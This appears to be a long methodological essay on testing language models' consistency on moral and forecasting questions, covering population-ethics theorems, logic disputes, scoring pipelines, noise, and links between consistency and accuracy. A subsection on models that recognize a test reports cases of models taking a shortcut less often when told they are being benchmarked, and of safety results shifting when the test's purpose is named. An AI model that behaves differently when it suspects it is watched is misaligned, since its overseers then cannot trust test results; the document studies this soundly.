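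If a tester used all five conditions as consistency relations, no model could pass. Any model that ranked all populations transitively would break at least one condition, and the tester would record an error even if the ranking was correct. It is better to ask the model whether it accepts each condition. Accepting all five is a mistake if the assumptions of the proof hold, but a total utilitarian can consistently reject the last one.

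Those assumptions are controversial. Thornley explains in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* that each use of Non-Elitism or General Non-Extreme Priority in the proof lowers someone's welfare only slightly, but repeated use turns an excellent life into a terrible one. The proof works only if a finite number of slight differences can connect any two levels of welfare.

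Thornley casts doubt on that assumption with a thought experiment by Roger Crisp. A soul waiting to be born must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster, which feels only mild pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. Each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, but many people think it would never become as good as Haydn's.

A "lexical" view represents this idea by giving each life two scores, one for higher goods such as love and autonomy and one for lower goods such as mild pleasure. The lower score matters only when the higher scores are equal. To compare populations, the view adds up each score across lives and applies the same rule to the totals. No slight change affects the higher score, so small steps can't lead from Haydn's life to a terrible one, and the view meets all five conditions.

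But the escape fails when a choice involves risk, as every real choice that affects who will exist does. Thornley replaces slight losses of welfare with slight increases in the risk of a loss, and proves that no ranking of risky prospects can meet the revised conditions, even if the lexical view is right about welfare.

Thomas (2016) suggests in *Topics in population ethics* that vagueness may offer a way around the theorems, and compares some of them to the sorites paradox. In that paradox, someone removes grains from a heap one at a time, argues that no single grain makes the difference, and concludes that one grain is still a heap. Simon Knutsson instead questions the conditions, because most of the theorems assume that happiness for some people can make up for the suffering of others.

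The exact wording of a condition matters too. Thornley notes that the proof needs a slightly stronger version of Weak Quality Addition than the one Arrhenius published. In the stronger version, the number of terrible lives must stay the same whatever population they join. A tester who used the published wording could accuse a model of contradicting itself when the proof doesn't show that it has.

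### Disputes about logic

Every consistency test also relies on some rules of logic, and a few logicians reject even the most familiar ones. Graham Priest argues that some contradictions are true, such as the one produced by "this sentence is false". *A Paraconsistent Solution to the Problem of Moral Dilemmas* extends this view to ethics, treating a dilemma as a contradiction that is both true and false. On this view, a model can be right to accept both a moral claim and its negation. But Priest thinks true contradictions are rare, so a model would need a special reason to accept one about the doctor.

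Intuitionists, whose logic comes from the philosophy of mathematics, don't assume that either a claim or its negation must be true. They may accept neither, but they can't deny both, because that is a contradiction in their logic too. A negation test is fair to them only if the model can answer "I accept neither" without calling both claims false.

Entailment has its own disputed cases. Vann McGee offered a counterexample to the rule behind most entailment tests, which is that "if P then Q" and P together entail Q. In the 1980 US presidential election, the Republican Ronald Reagan was far ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, and another Republican, John Anderson, was a distant third. It seemed right that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. By the rule, these entail that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, which seemed wrong because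 Carter was more likely to win than Anderson. Many philosophers defend the rule and attribute the problem to putting one "if" inside another, a construction that testers can avoid.

Deontic logic produces similar oddities. In the legal philosopher Alf Ross's example, standard deontic logic implies that if you have a duty to post a letter, you have a duty to post it or burn it. A model that accepts the first duty and rejects the second breaks this rule but agrees with most people's intuitions. Defenders of the rule reply that the second claim is true but misleading, because it suggests that burning the letter would be good enough. These disputes don't affect the doctor's three questions about principle, facts and verdict, which need only a short argument that nearly all logicians accept.

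### How far each relation can be trusted

The table lists these general problems and those specific to each family. "Conditional" means the relation holds if the tester meets the conditions given, and "contested" means the test assumes a position that a substantial number of philosophers reject.

| Family | Moral questions | Other philosophical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Nearly every view, as long as the new wording has the same meaning and doesn't suggest a different moral standard | Nearly every view, as long as terms such as "freely" keep their meaning |
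| Symmetry | Nearly every view for names alone; contested for kinship, distance and nationality | Conditional: rival theories must agree that the swapped feature is irrelevant |
| Negation | Nearly every view that a model must not accept both "wrong" and "not wrong"; conditional that it must accept one, since the case may be indeterminate; contested for "must" and "must not", because of dilemmas | Nearly every view that a model must not accept both a claim and its negation, except for paradoxes; conditional that it must accept one |
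| Entailment | Conditional: the principle has no unstated exceptions, and the premises are few or nearly certain | Conditional: the key terms keep their meaning, and the premises are few or nearly certain |
| Ordering | Conditional when only one factor changes and its direction is agreed; contested for trade-offs | Conditional: for example, replacing more of a brain can't strengthen the case that the same person survives |
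| Probability | Contested: assumes that moral credences should obey the rules of probability | Conditional: the tester uses only logical relations that someone has already worked out, and the claims are not indeterminate |

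## Turning the relations into a scored test suite

A single violation proves that a model made an error, but it doesn't show how often the model makes such errors or whether another model makes fewer. To find that out, a tester needs many sets of questions and a fixed way of scoring the answers. The work has seven steps: choose base questions, generate related ones, verify that the relation holds between them, ask each question in a separate session, extract the answers, score the violations and combine the scores.

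### The pipeline, step by step

Paleka and colleagues automated all seven steps for forecasts. They collected more than 500 base questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, and 242 passed a check for clarity. They also had a language model write questions from news articles. Articles report things that happened, so the answer to most of these questions would be "yes". To correct for this, a model replaced some of the people, places and organizations in the questions with others.

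Checks such as And and Cond combine two base questions, and random combinations can be absurd. The researchers' example is whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030, given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. A model may do badly on such questions only because they are strange. For each of these checks, the researchers therefore had a language model rate 2,000 possible combinations by how relevant their questions were to each other, and kept the highest-rated ones.

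GPT-4o then wrote the related questions, and a further model call filtered out faulty sets, such as those in which the second question didn't negate the first. Mismatches can easily slip in. In one of the researchers' own examples, about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars, the deadline in the title is the start of 2030, but the detailed criteria accept a landing up to the end of that year. A paraphrase based on the title and one based on the criteria would therefore have different correct probabilities.

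The finished suite had 200 sets of website questions and 300 sets of news questions for each of the ten checks. Each question went to the model separately. Some models had to reply with only a number between 0 and 1. Others reasoned first. The researchers worried that a strict format would harm the reasoning, so they used GPT-4o mini to extract the number from these replies.

Besides the trader's guaranteed profit, the researchers used a second score that allows for random error. It treats the model as if it simulated the world 400 times and reported how often the event happened. For a credence of *p* in a claim and *q* in its negation, the score is

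|*p* + *q* − 1| / √(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) + 0.001)

A score above 0.129 counts as a violation, because a forecaster with only this random error would exceed it about 1% of the time. The pair (0.5, 0.59) scores 0.128 and passes, while (0.5, 0.6) scores 0.143 and fails. The figure of 400 simulations is assumed, though, rather than based on how much any model's answers vary. The failure rate also depends on which score is used. On the website questions, o1-mini failed the But check 60% of the time by the profit score and 79% by this one.

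### Where false alarms come from

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) searched 1,024 papers, found 191 relations in 44 of them and turned 36 of the relations into tests. Simple programs made the easy changes to the inputs, such as typing errors, and the language model Hermes 2 made harder ones, such as paraphrases. They ran 560,000 tests and 18% failed, though the rate varied with the task.

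| Task | Form of the answer | Tests that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about a passage | Free text | 12% |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | One of three labels | 17% |
| Rate how positive a text is | A number | 25% |
| Name the relation between two people or things | Free text | 32% |

Free-text answers caused many of the false alarms. The program often failed to match "unknown" with an answer that said the same thing in different words. It also counted "son" and "successor" as a contradiction, though both describe how Charles II was related to Charles I. Tasks with fixed labels didn't have this problem, which is a good reason to ask for moral verdicts in a fixed set of words.

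The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the question. One "misspelling" turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognize.

The researchers read three failures from each combination of model, task and relation, and about 62% of the failures they read were real errors. A relation that failed thousands of times therefore counted no more than one that failed a few times, so the share of real errors among all the failures could be quite different.

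Repeating a failed test doesn't separate real errors from false alarms either, because a badly changed question is still badly changed in every run. Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Of these, 28% failed in all ten runs and 8% failed only in the first. Among the failures they had read, 21% of the real errors and 23% of the false alarms failed every time.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes the software that the researchers also released. The user supplies a model, a list of questions without answers, a prompt for the task and the relations to test. LLMORPH writes the changed questions, sends the original and changed questions to the model and compares the answers. It treats two texts as equivalent if their similarity is at least 0.8, where 1 means the same, and as different if it is at most 0.4. Its report lists every question and answer and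 flags sets that don't meet the relation's conditions.

In one example, GPT-4o read that "the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque" and had to name a geological feature formed by glaciers, using only that sentence. It answered "unknown", but after LLMORPH added extra spaces, it answered "cirque". The researchers consider "unknown" correct because they think cirques form glaciers and not the other way round, though glaciers do carve out cirques. The test finds the inconsistency without anyone having to decide which answer is correct.

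False-alarm rates in LLMORPH ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task, so a tester should read a sample of failures for each relation before trusting its score. By default, LLMORPH also uses the model being tested to write the changed questions. Using a different model is safer, since a model may handle its own phrasing more easily.

### Subtracting the noise

Suppose a model answers "permissible" in 90% of runs on a question and "wrong" in the other 10%. Two runs with the same wording will disagree 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). A 20% flip rate after rewording the question is therefore little evidence that the rewording has much effect, since a drop from 90% "permissible" to 87.5% would produce it.

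In general, let *p* and *q* be the probabilities of "permissible" for the two wordings. The flip rate between them is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), and their noise floors are 2*p*(1 − *p*) and 2*q*(1 − *q*). A little algebra gives

flip rate − average noise floor = (*p* − *q*)²

With probabilities of 90% for the original wording and 60% for the rewording, the flip rate is 42% and the noise floors are 18% and 48%, which average 33%. The flip rate exceeds that average by 9 percentage points, which is the square of the shift in probability (0.3²). A tester who measured the noise only on the original wording would have attributed 24 points to the rewording. Because the shift is squared, a small excess can result from a large shift. If flips exceed the noise by 4 points, the typical shift in probability is 20 points.

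Zheng and colleagues note that replies can vary because of differences in software and hardware, even when random sampling is turned off and the model always picks the most probable next word.

Taking the majority answer from several runs reduces noise mainly when a model gives one answer much more often than the other. If a model outputs "permissible" 90% of the time, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, while two majorities of five runs each disagree only 1.7% of the time. If it outputs "permissible" 60% of the time, the disagreement rate falls only from 48% to 43%. Users usually ask once, so testers who report majority results should also report single-run results.

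### How many sets are enough

If a model failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failure in 300 random tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.

This applies only to questions drawn in the same way. Passing 300 tests about quarrels between roommates is little evidence that a model will be consistent about medical secrets. Passing also doesn't rule out failures that a deliberate search would find, as one did for Leela.

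When failures are common, the number of question sets determines how precisely the tester can estimate their rate. With 200 independent sets and a failure rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so o1-mini's 58% on negation and 56% on paraphrase are too close to tell apart. Paleka and colleagues could afford only 50 sets per check for the larger o1-preview, which doubles the margin to 14 points. The true margins are probably wider for checks that combine questions. Filling 200 pairs takes 400 questions, so some of the 242 website questions must appear more than once, and one misunderstood question can then cause several failures.

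Small differences take far larger samples to detect. A tester would need about 3,100 independent pairs of each kind to distinguish a flip rate of 20% from a noise floor of 18%, if the difference must be twice its standard error. About 100 of each would be enough to distinguish a flip rate of 30% from the same noise floor.

### Models that always give the same answer

In the catalog of 191 relations, the most common requirement is that the answer stays the same. A suite built mostly from such relations would give a very high score to a model that always says "permissible", no matter how many tests the suite contained. That model would fail only the relations that require different answers, such as negation.

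Similarly, a forecaster who always answers 50% passes seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks. The last column of the table gives the trader's guaranteed profit on each check, calculated with the researchers' formula.

| Check | With 0.5 for every answer | Result | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Pass | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 0.5 = 0.5 | Pass | 0 |
| Consequence | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass | 0 |
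| AndOr | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 | Pass | 0 |
| And | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass | 0 |
| Or | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | Pass | 0 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 | Pass | 0 |
| But | 0.5 is not 0.5 + 0.5 | Fail | 0.170 |
| Cond | 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5 | Fail | 0.069 |
| CondCond | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5 | Fail | 0.185 |

The average profit is 0.042 for a forecaster who knows nothing, compared with 0.06 for o1-mini on both sets of questions. The know-nothing forecaster would therefore have looked more consistent than one of the best reasoning models of 2024. A tester can guard against this by running a few such dummy forecasters through the suite and reporting their scores alongside the real models' scores.

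### Refusals, "it depends" and model judges

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 questions, each in two wordings. The model answers both versions of 60 questions and contradicts itself on 6 of them. It answers only one version of another 25 and refuses both versions of the remaining 15. The flip rate is 10% if the tester drops every question with a refusal, 6% if all refusals count as passes, and 31% if one-sided refusals count as failures and double refusals as passes.

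The best report gives all the counts, because whether a refusal is inconsistent depends on the relation being tested. In a rewording or symmetry test, the two questions are equivalent, so refusing only one of them is inconsistent. But in an entailment test, a model that won't commit to the principle hasn't contradicted anything.

"It depends" is often the most sensible answer to a short moral question. The tester can ask what it depends on, write that fact into the story and ask again in a new session. If the stated factor is whether the police are already holding the patient, the model's verdict should differ between a version in which they are and one in which they aren't. If the verdict is the same in both, the stated factor makes no difference to the verdict.

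Free-text replies must be sorted into verdicts, and a model used as the judge adds errors. With two possible labels, a judge that mislabels 5% of replies at random will make a perfectly consistent model appear to flip on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of pairs. At 19%, the error rate of GPT-4o mini in Elkins and Chun's study, the figure would be 31%. The judge should see one reply at a time, since a judge that sees both may give them matching labels. People should also label a sample of the replies, including the hedged ones, to measure the judge's error rate.

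### Combining the checks

A single overall score depends on how many tests of each kind the suite contains. If it has eight rewording tests, one symmetry test and one negation test, a model that always says "yes" fails only the negation test and scores 90%. Giving each kind equal weight keeps the rewording tests from dominating the score, but the same model would still get 67%.

Checks also differ in how easy they are to pass by luck. A tester can adjust for this with

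adjusted score = (pass rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

Random yes-or-no answers pass an entailment test with two premises seven times in eight, and a negation test half the time. Adjusted for chance, a pass rate of 93.75% on the entailment test and a pass rate of 75% on the negation test both become 0.5. The adjustment doesn't help against constant answers, because they aren't random.

Even a well-weighted total score becomes less useful once developers train on it. When Paleka and colleagues repaired forecasts using one relation, the others did not reliably improve. They suggest drawing checks at random during training, or having a second model look for checks that the first is likely to fail. A tester should also keep some relations out of training, because new questions for a trained relation show only whether the model has learned that relation. If training used rewording and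 negation, for example, an improvement on ordering tests would be better evidence that the model's judgment had become more coherent.

### Models that recognize a test

Some models behave differently when there are signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which it calls very tentative, that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

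What a model is told about a test's purpose may affect its results more than being told that it is a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that models' success rate in safety tests changed significantly when they were told what the evaluation measured, but not when they were told only that they were being evaluated. Naming the wrong objective moved the results substantially in the opposite direction.

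A consistency test is harder for a model to recognize than most tests, because each question looks ordinary on its own and the model can't see the others. But a model that suspects it is being tested for fairness may answer both versions more carefully, which would make the flip rate too low. If it recognizes only one version as a test, perhaps because the edit reads oddly, the suspicion itself may cause a flip.

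cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaving the same whether or not one expects to be tested. That is a consistency relation too, and a tester can check it by telling the model the purpose of the test in a random half of the sessions. If the violation rate drops, the rate in the other half probably depends on how often the model guesses the purpose. Searching the model's written reasoning for such guesses is a less dependable method. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), warns that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

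### A small suite for the doctor's case

The following suite covers all six families with 13 prompts. Every prompt except the fifth and the last begins with the same story:

"Daniel tells his doctor in confidence that he plans to attack a former colleague. There is a 50% chance that he will carry out the attack, which would blind the colleague. Only a warning would prevent the attack."

Each yes-or-no prompt ends with these instructions: "'Permissible' means 'not wrong'. Assume that some moral claims are true. Answer 'yes', 'no', 'no fact of the matter' or 'I don't know'." Half of the runs list "no" before "yes". The tester sends each prompt ten times, always in a new session. The answers in the last column are invented.

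| | Prompt | Invented answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it permissible for the doctor to warn the colleague? | 9 of 10 "yes" |
| 2 | Is it permissible for the physician to alert the colleague? | 8 of 10 "yes" |
| 3 | Prompt 1, with Daniel renamed Mark | 9 of 10 "yes" |
| 4 | Is it wrong for the doctor to warn the colleague? | 8 of 10 "yes" |
| 5 | Is it permissible for a doctor to break a patient's confidence in every case where nothing else would prevent an attack that is at least 50% likely and would blind someone? | 10 of 10 "yes" |
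| 6 | Is breaking Daniel's confidence the only way to prevent an attack that is at least 50% likely and would blind someone? | 10 of 10 "yes" |
| 7 | Prompt 1, with a 10% chance of attack | 7 of 10 "yes" |
| 8 | Prompt 1, with a 90% chance of attack | 10 of 10 "yes" |
| 9 | How likely is it that warning the colleague is permissible? | 80% on average |
| 10 | How likely is it that warning the colleague is wrong? | 25% on average |
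| 11 | How likely is it that doctors must never break a patient's confidence, whatever the circumstances? | 20% on average |
| 12 | Assume that doctors may sometimes break a patient's confidence. How likely is it that warning the colleague is permissible? | 75% on average |
| 13 | A patient who threatens nobody asks a doctor to keep a diagnosis secret. Is it permissible for the doctor to reveal it to the patient's colleagues as a joke? | 0 of 10 "yes" |

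The last prompt is a control with an undisputed answer, to catch a model that says "yes" to everything. The invented answers to all the other yes-or-no prompts were "no". The final column of the score sheet shows how a dummy that always answers "yes" or "50%" would score.

| Test | Prompts | Required pattern | Invented result | Model | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 1, 2 | Flips no more often than noise | Flip rate 26%, noise floor 28% | Pass | Pass |
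| Symmetry | 1, 3 | Flips no more often than noise | Flip rate 18%, noise floor 20% | Pass | Pass |
| Negation | 1, 4 | Opposite verdicts | "Yes" to both, surplus +0.7 | Fail | Fail |
| Entailment | 5, 6, 1 | Not "yes, yes, no" | "Yes, yes, yes" | Pass | Pass |
| Ordering | 7, 1, 8 | "Yes" never becomes less common | 70%, 90%, 100% | Pass | Pass |
| Probability, sum | 9, 10 | Total of 100% | 105%, profit 0.004 | Pass | Pass |
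| Probability, product | 9, 11, 12 | Prompt 9 = (1 − prompt 11) × prompt 12 | 80% instead of 60%, profit 0.049 | Fail | Fail |
| Control | 13 | "No" | "No" | Pass | Fail |

The tester calculates the noise floors from the repeated runs. Ten runs of the first prompt make 45 pairs, and 9 of them (20%) disagree. For the second prompt, 16 of the 45 pairs (36%) disagree, and the average is 28%. Ten runs of each prompt are too few to rule out a modest effect of the wording, so a pass here means only that the tester found no sign of an effect.

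The negation failure is much clearer. The model denied that the warning was permissible in one of ten runs, so a consistent model would have called the warning wrong about once in ten. This model called it wrong eight times, and chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Yet it put the probability that the warning is wrong at only 25%, which suggests that it leans toward the word "yes". The tester could check this by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. The two failed tests share no prompts, so at least two of the model's thirteen answers must change for it to pass both.

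To say anything about the model in general, the tester would have to repeat the suite with many other stories. With 300 stories, two runs of each prompt would be enough to estimate the average noise floor, for a total of 7,800 sessions. The number of passes would still be a poor summary, because in this example the model passes six of the eight tests and the dummy, which never reads the story, passes five.

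## Which tests track accuracy where the answers are known

A model can pass a consistency test and still be wrong. To find out how strongly a pass suggests that the model is right, a tester can run the same tests on questions with known answers and compare consistency with accuracy. The tester can't make this comparison on moral questions that have no answer key.

### Ten checks compared with real outcomes

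Paleka and colleagues chose forecasting questions with known outcomes that resolved after the models' training data ended. They built forecasters from eight models, with and without written reasoning. Each forecaster received a violation score on each of their ten checks and a Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. Lower is better on both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The table uses the trader's guaranteed profit as the violation score.

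| Check | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only the two checks on chains of conditional probabilities, Cond and CondCond, have correlations above 0.7 on both sets of questions. The researchers conclude that Bayesian checks are the best stand-ins for accuracy, but ExpEvidence also uses conditional probabilities and did badly. Another explanation is that checks a forecaster can pass by always answering 50% may penalize a well-informed forecaster for giving bolder numbers. Cond, CondCond and But are the three checks that such a forecaster fails, and they have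 the three highest correlations on the news questions. This explanation is incomplete too, because But reached only 0.20 on the website questions.

Some of the differences between checks come from the choice of score. The correlation for ExpEvidence on website questions rises from 0.20 to 0.77 with the researchers' other score, which allows for random error. The correlations for Cond and CondCond stay at about 0.7 or higher on both sets.

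There were also few forecasters. With a dozen independent forecasters, the 95% range around a correlation of 0.60 runs from about 0.04 to 0.87, and the range around −0.36 runs from about −0.77 to 0.27. These ranges overlap, so the change of sign for negation could be due to chance. Two forecasters built on the same model aren't independent, so the true ranges are even wider.

General ability may drive both scores, since better models tend to be more consistent and better at forecasting. The researchers found that Brier scores correlated with error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, at 0.55 for website questions and 0.38 for news questions. The correlation with the combined consistency score was slightly stronger. To separate consistency from ability, a tester would need forecasters of similar ability that differ in consistency. Chess gives some reason to expect that consistency and ability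 can vary separately. More search made Leela both stronger and more consistent, but Fluri and colleagues concluded that consistency doesn't necessarily follow playing strength across engines of different designs.

### A higher correlation on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across their 15 models. Coherence separated the models much more sharply than accuracy did. Of the 105 pairs, 101 differed clearly in the trader's guaranteed profit, but only 32 in Brier score.

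Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic. If the guaranteed profit is *d*, at least one credence must move by *d* or more to make the set coherent. Moving to the nearest coherent set therefore lowers the total squared error by at least *d*², whatever the stock does. For Mistral Small 3.2, with an average profit of 0.199 on 14 claims, the reduction is at least 0.003 per claim. That is about a seventh of the gap between the best and worst Brier scores, which were 0.197 and 0.216.

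The task may also favor a high correlation. Daily returns are very hard to predict. A forecaster who ignored the price history and took all 14 probabilities from a standard bell curve would be perfectly coherent. If returns followed that curve, the forecaster's expected Brier score would be about 0.205, close to the middle of the models' range. Using one simple distribution would do less well on questions where accuracy depends on knowledge. Several of the models may also have seen the actual returns in training, and a model that remembered them would be accurate and coherent.

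### Which of a model's answers to trust

A user can't tell from correlations across models which of a single model's answers are right. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, looked for signs that an individual answer is right, using 16 models and six sets of questions. They put an irrelevant sentence in front of each question. For instance, an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace began with the remark that many tourists had visited an ancient castle. They compared 30 answers to the original question with 30 answers to altered versions. Their score, cross-contextual consistency, is high when the two sets of answers have similar distributions.

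The table compares this score with three alternatives. Each number is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Questions | Added sentence | Same question repeated | Paraphrases | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| Facts in long answers | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
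| Programming | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| Short factual questions | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| Common sense | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| High-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

Adding a sentence worked best on all six sets, but its lead over repeating the question was only 0.015 to 0.079. Paraphrasing did worse than repetition every time. Wu and colleagues note that a paraphrase can change a question's meaning, which would make answers vary for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. A tester who has repeated every question to measure the noise floor therefore already has most of the information these methods provide.

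How well consistency predicts accuracy depends heavily on the subject. On arithmetic problems, stable answers are usually right, but on high-school statistics, even the best score predicts which answers are right barely better than guessing would. Nobody knows whether moral questions are more like arithmetic or statistics in this respect.

### Repairing one relation at a time

If consistency were a single skill, improving a model on one relation should improve it on others. Fluri and colleagues tested this with two prompts. Their prompt to write out the opposite question should help with negation, and another that told the model to first restate the question in a standard form should help with paraphrases. The table shows the share of strong violations.

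| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, opposite question | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, standard form | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, opposite question | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, standard form | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |

In both models, writing out the opposite question reduced negation failures but increased paraphrase failures. The increase for GPT-4 was five questions out of 104, which is weak evidence of a real trade-off, but there is no sign of a benefit for paraphrases. The standard-form prompt did not achieve even its own purpose. The models often restated two paraphrases differently, and the extra instructions probably interfered with their answers.

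Paleka and colleagues' repair method, ArbitrageForecaster, adjusts a forecast to fit the model's answers to related questions. They applied it up to four times in a row. It helped most with negation, less with paraphrases and least with ExpEvidence. A version that used both negation and paraphrases improved on both, but they saw no reliable improvement on other checks or in accuracy.

The lack of any gain in accuracy is compatible with the fact that coherent credences have a smaller total error across a set of questions whatever happens, because the error on a single question can still rise. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation, and the repair changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. If the claim is true, the squared error on the negation falls from 0.25 to 0.16, but the squared error on the claim rises from 0.09 to 0.16. ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of the adjusted forecasts,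 and it may be the one that got worse.

### Training on outcomes

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for accuracy and then measured its consistency. The training set contained about 52,000 questions that another model had written from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Most of the news questions asked for the name of a person or place. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and how well the stated probability matched the outcome, but not on consistency.

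The trained model made better forecasts and was also more consistent on nine of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks, as measured by the trader's profit. The profit fell by 75% on And, 67% on Consequence and 33% on Paraphrase, but rose by 46% on Negation. The main text reports an overall improvement of 44%, but the appendix gives 15%, which matches the results for the ten checks. On the score that allows for random error, the overall improvement was only 4%.

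Outcome training therefore improved several untargeted relations, which the prompts and ArbitrageForecaster didn't reliably do. The increase in negation failures may come from the main training task, in which the model named its best guess and stated its confidence in it. If the model did the same on yes-or-no questions, it might report 80% confidence in "no" when it should report a 20% chance of "yes".

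The results also suggest that correlations across forecasters are a poor guide to one model's progress. Cond had the highest correlation with accuracy on the website questions, yet training reduced the profit on Cond by only 15%, and on CondCond by 3%. Those two checks would have shown little improvement, and the negation check would have indicated that the model had got worse.

### Steadier moral verdicts without better ones

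Moral training can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 on 156 dilemmas from four classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for the ones it judged best. The researchers hoped that a model that argued better would also judge better.

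They then tested the model on other material. The table also shows the results of putting four chosen examples in the model's prompt instead of training it.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options change places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
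| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

The first row uses the morally unclear scenarios of Scherrer and colleagues, and the second and third use everyday conflicts from ELEPHANT. After training, order flips fell by more than half, but the model still sided with both narrators almost as often as before and did slightly worse on fables. A tester who measured only order flips would have reported a clear success. Some of the drop in order flips may reflect less random variation, since a more decisive model also changes its answer less often when given the same prompt twice.

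The improvement didn't even carry over to the same relation in a different task. When the trained model judged which of two arguments was better, its preference depended on their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reach one from whatever premises the user supplies.

The accuracy result comes from one small model, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. Choosing the moral of a fable tests reading comprehension as much as moral judgment. But two variants of the training also reduced order flips, and both sided with narrators more often than the main version did. One of these variants used invented dilemmas in place of the novels.

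### Why a rule cannot pick out the truth

There is also a theoretical reason why consistency can improve without accuracy. It emerged from work on contrast-consistent search, a method that applies the negation rule inside a model. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to find out what a model treats as true without relying on its outputs or an answer key.

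The method gives the model each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records its activations, the numbers that it computes while processing the text. A probe, which is a simple formula, turns each set of activations into a number between 0 and 1. Call the two results *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training adjusts the probe to make this sum as small as possible:

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

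The first term is the negation rule, which requires the two numbers to add up to 1. The second stops the probe from satisfying that rule by always giving 0.5. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features other than truth would behave this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, even one unrelated to the right answers. For example, let *h* be 1 for questions with an odd number of letters and 0 for the rest, and set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The first term is then (*h* − *h*)² = 0, and the second is also 0 because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0.

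A model can answer ten negation pairs in 4¹⁰ patterns of "yes" and "no", or about a million. Of these, 2¹⁰, or 1,024, pass every test, but only one is correct on every question. The tests rule out 99.9% of the patterns but don't help identify the correct one among the rest.

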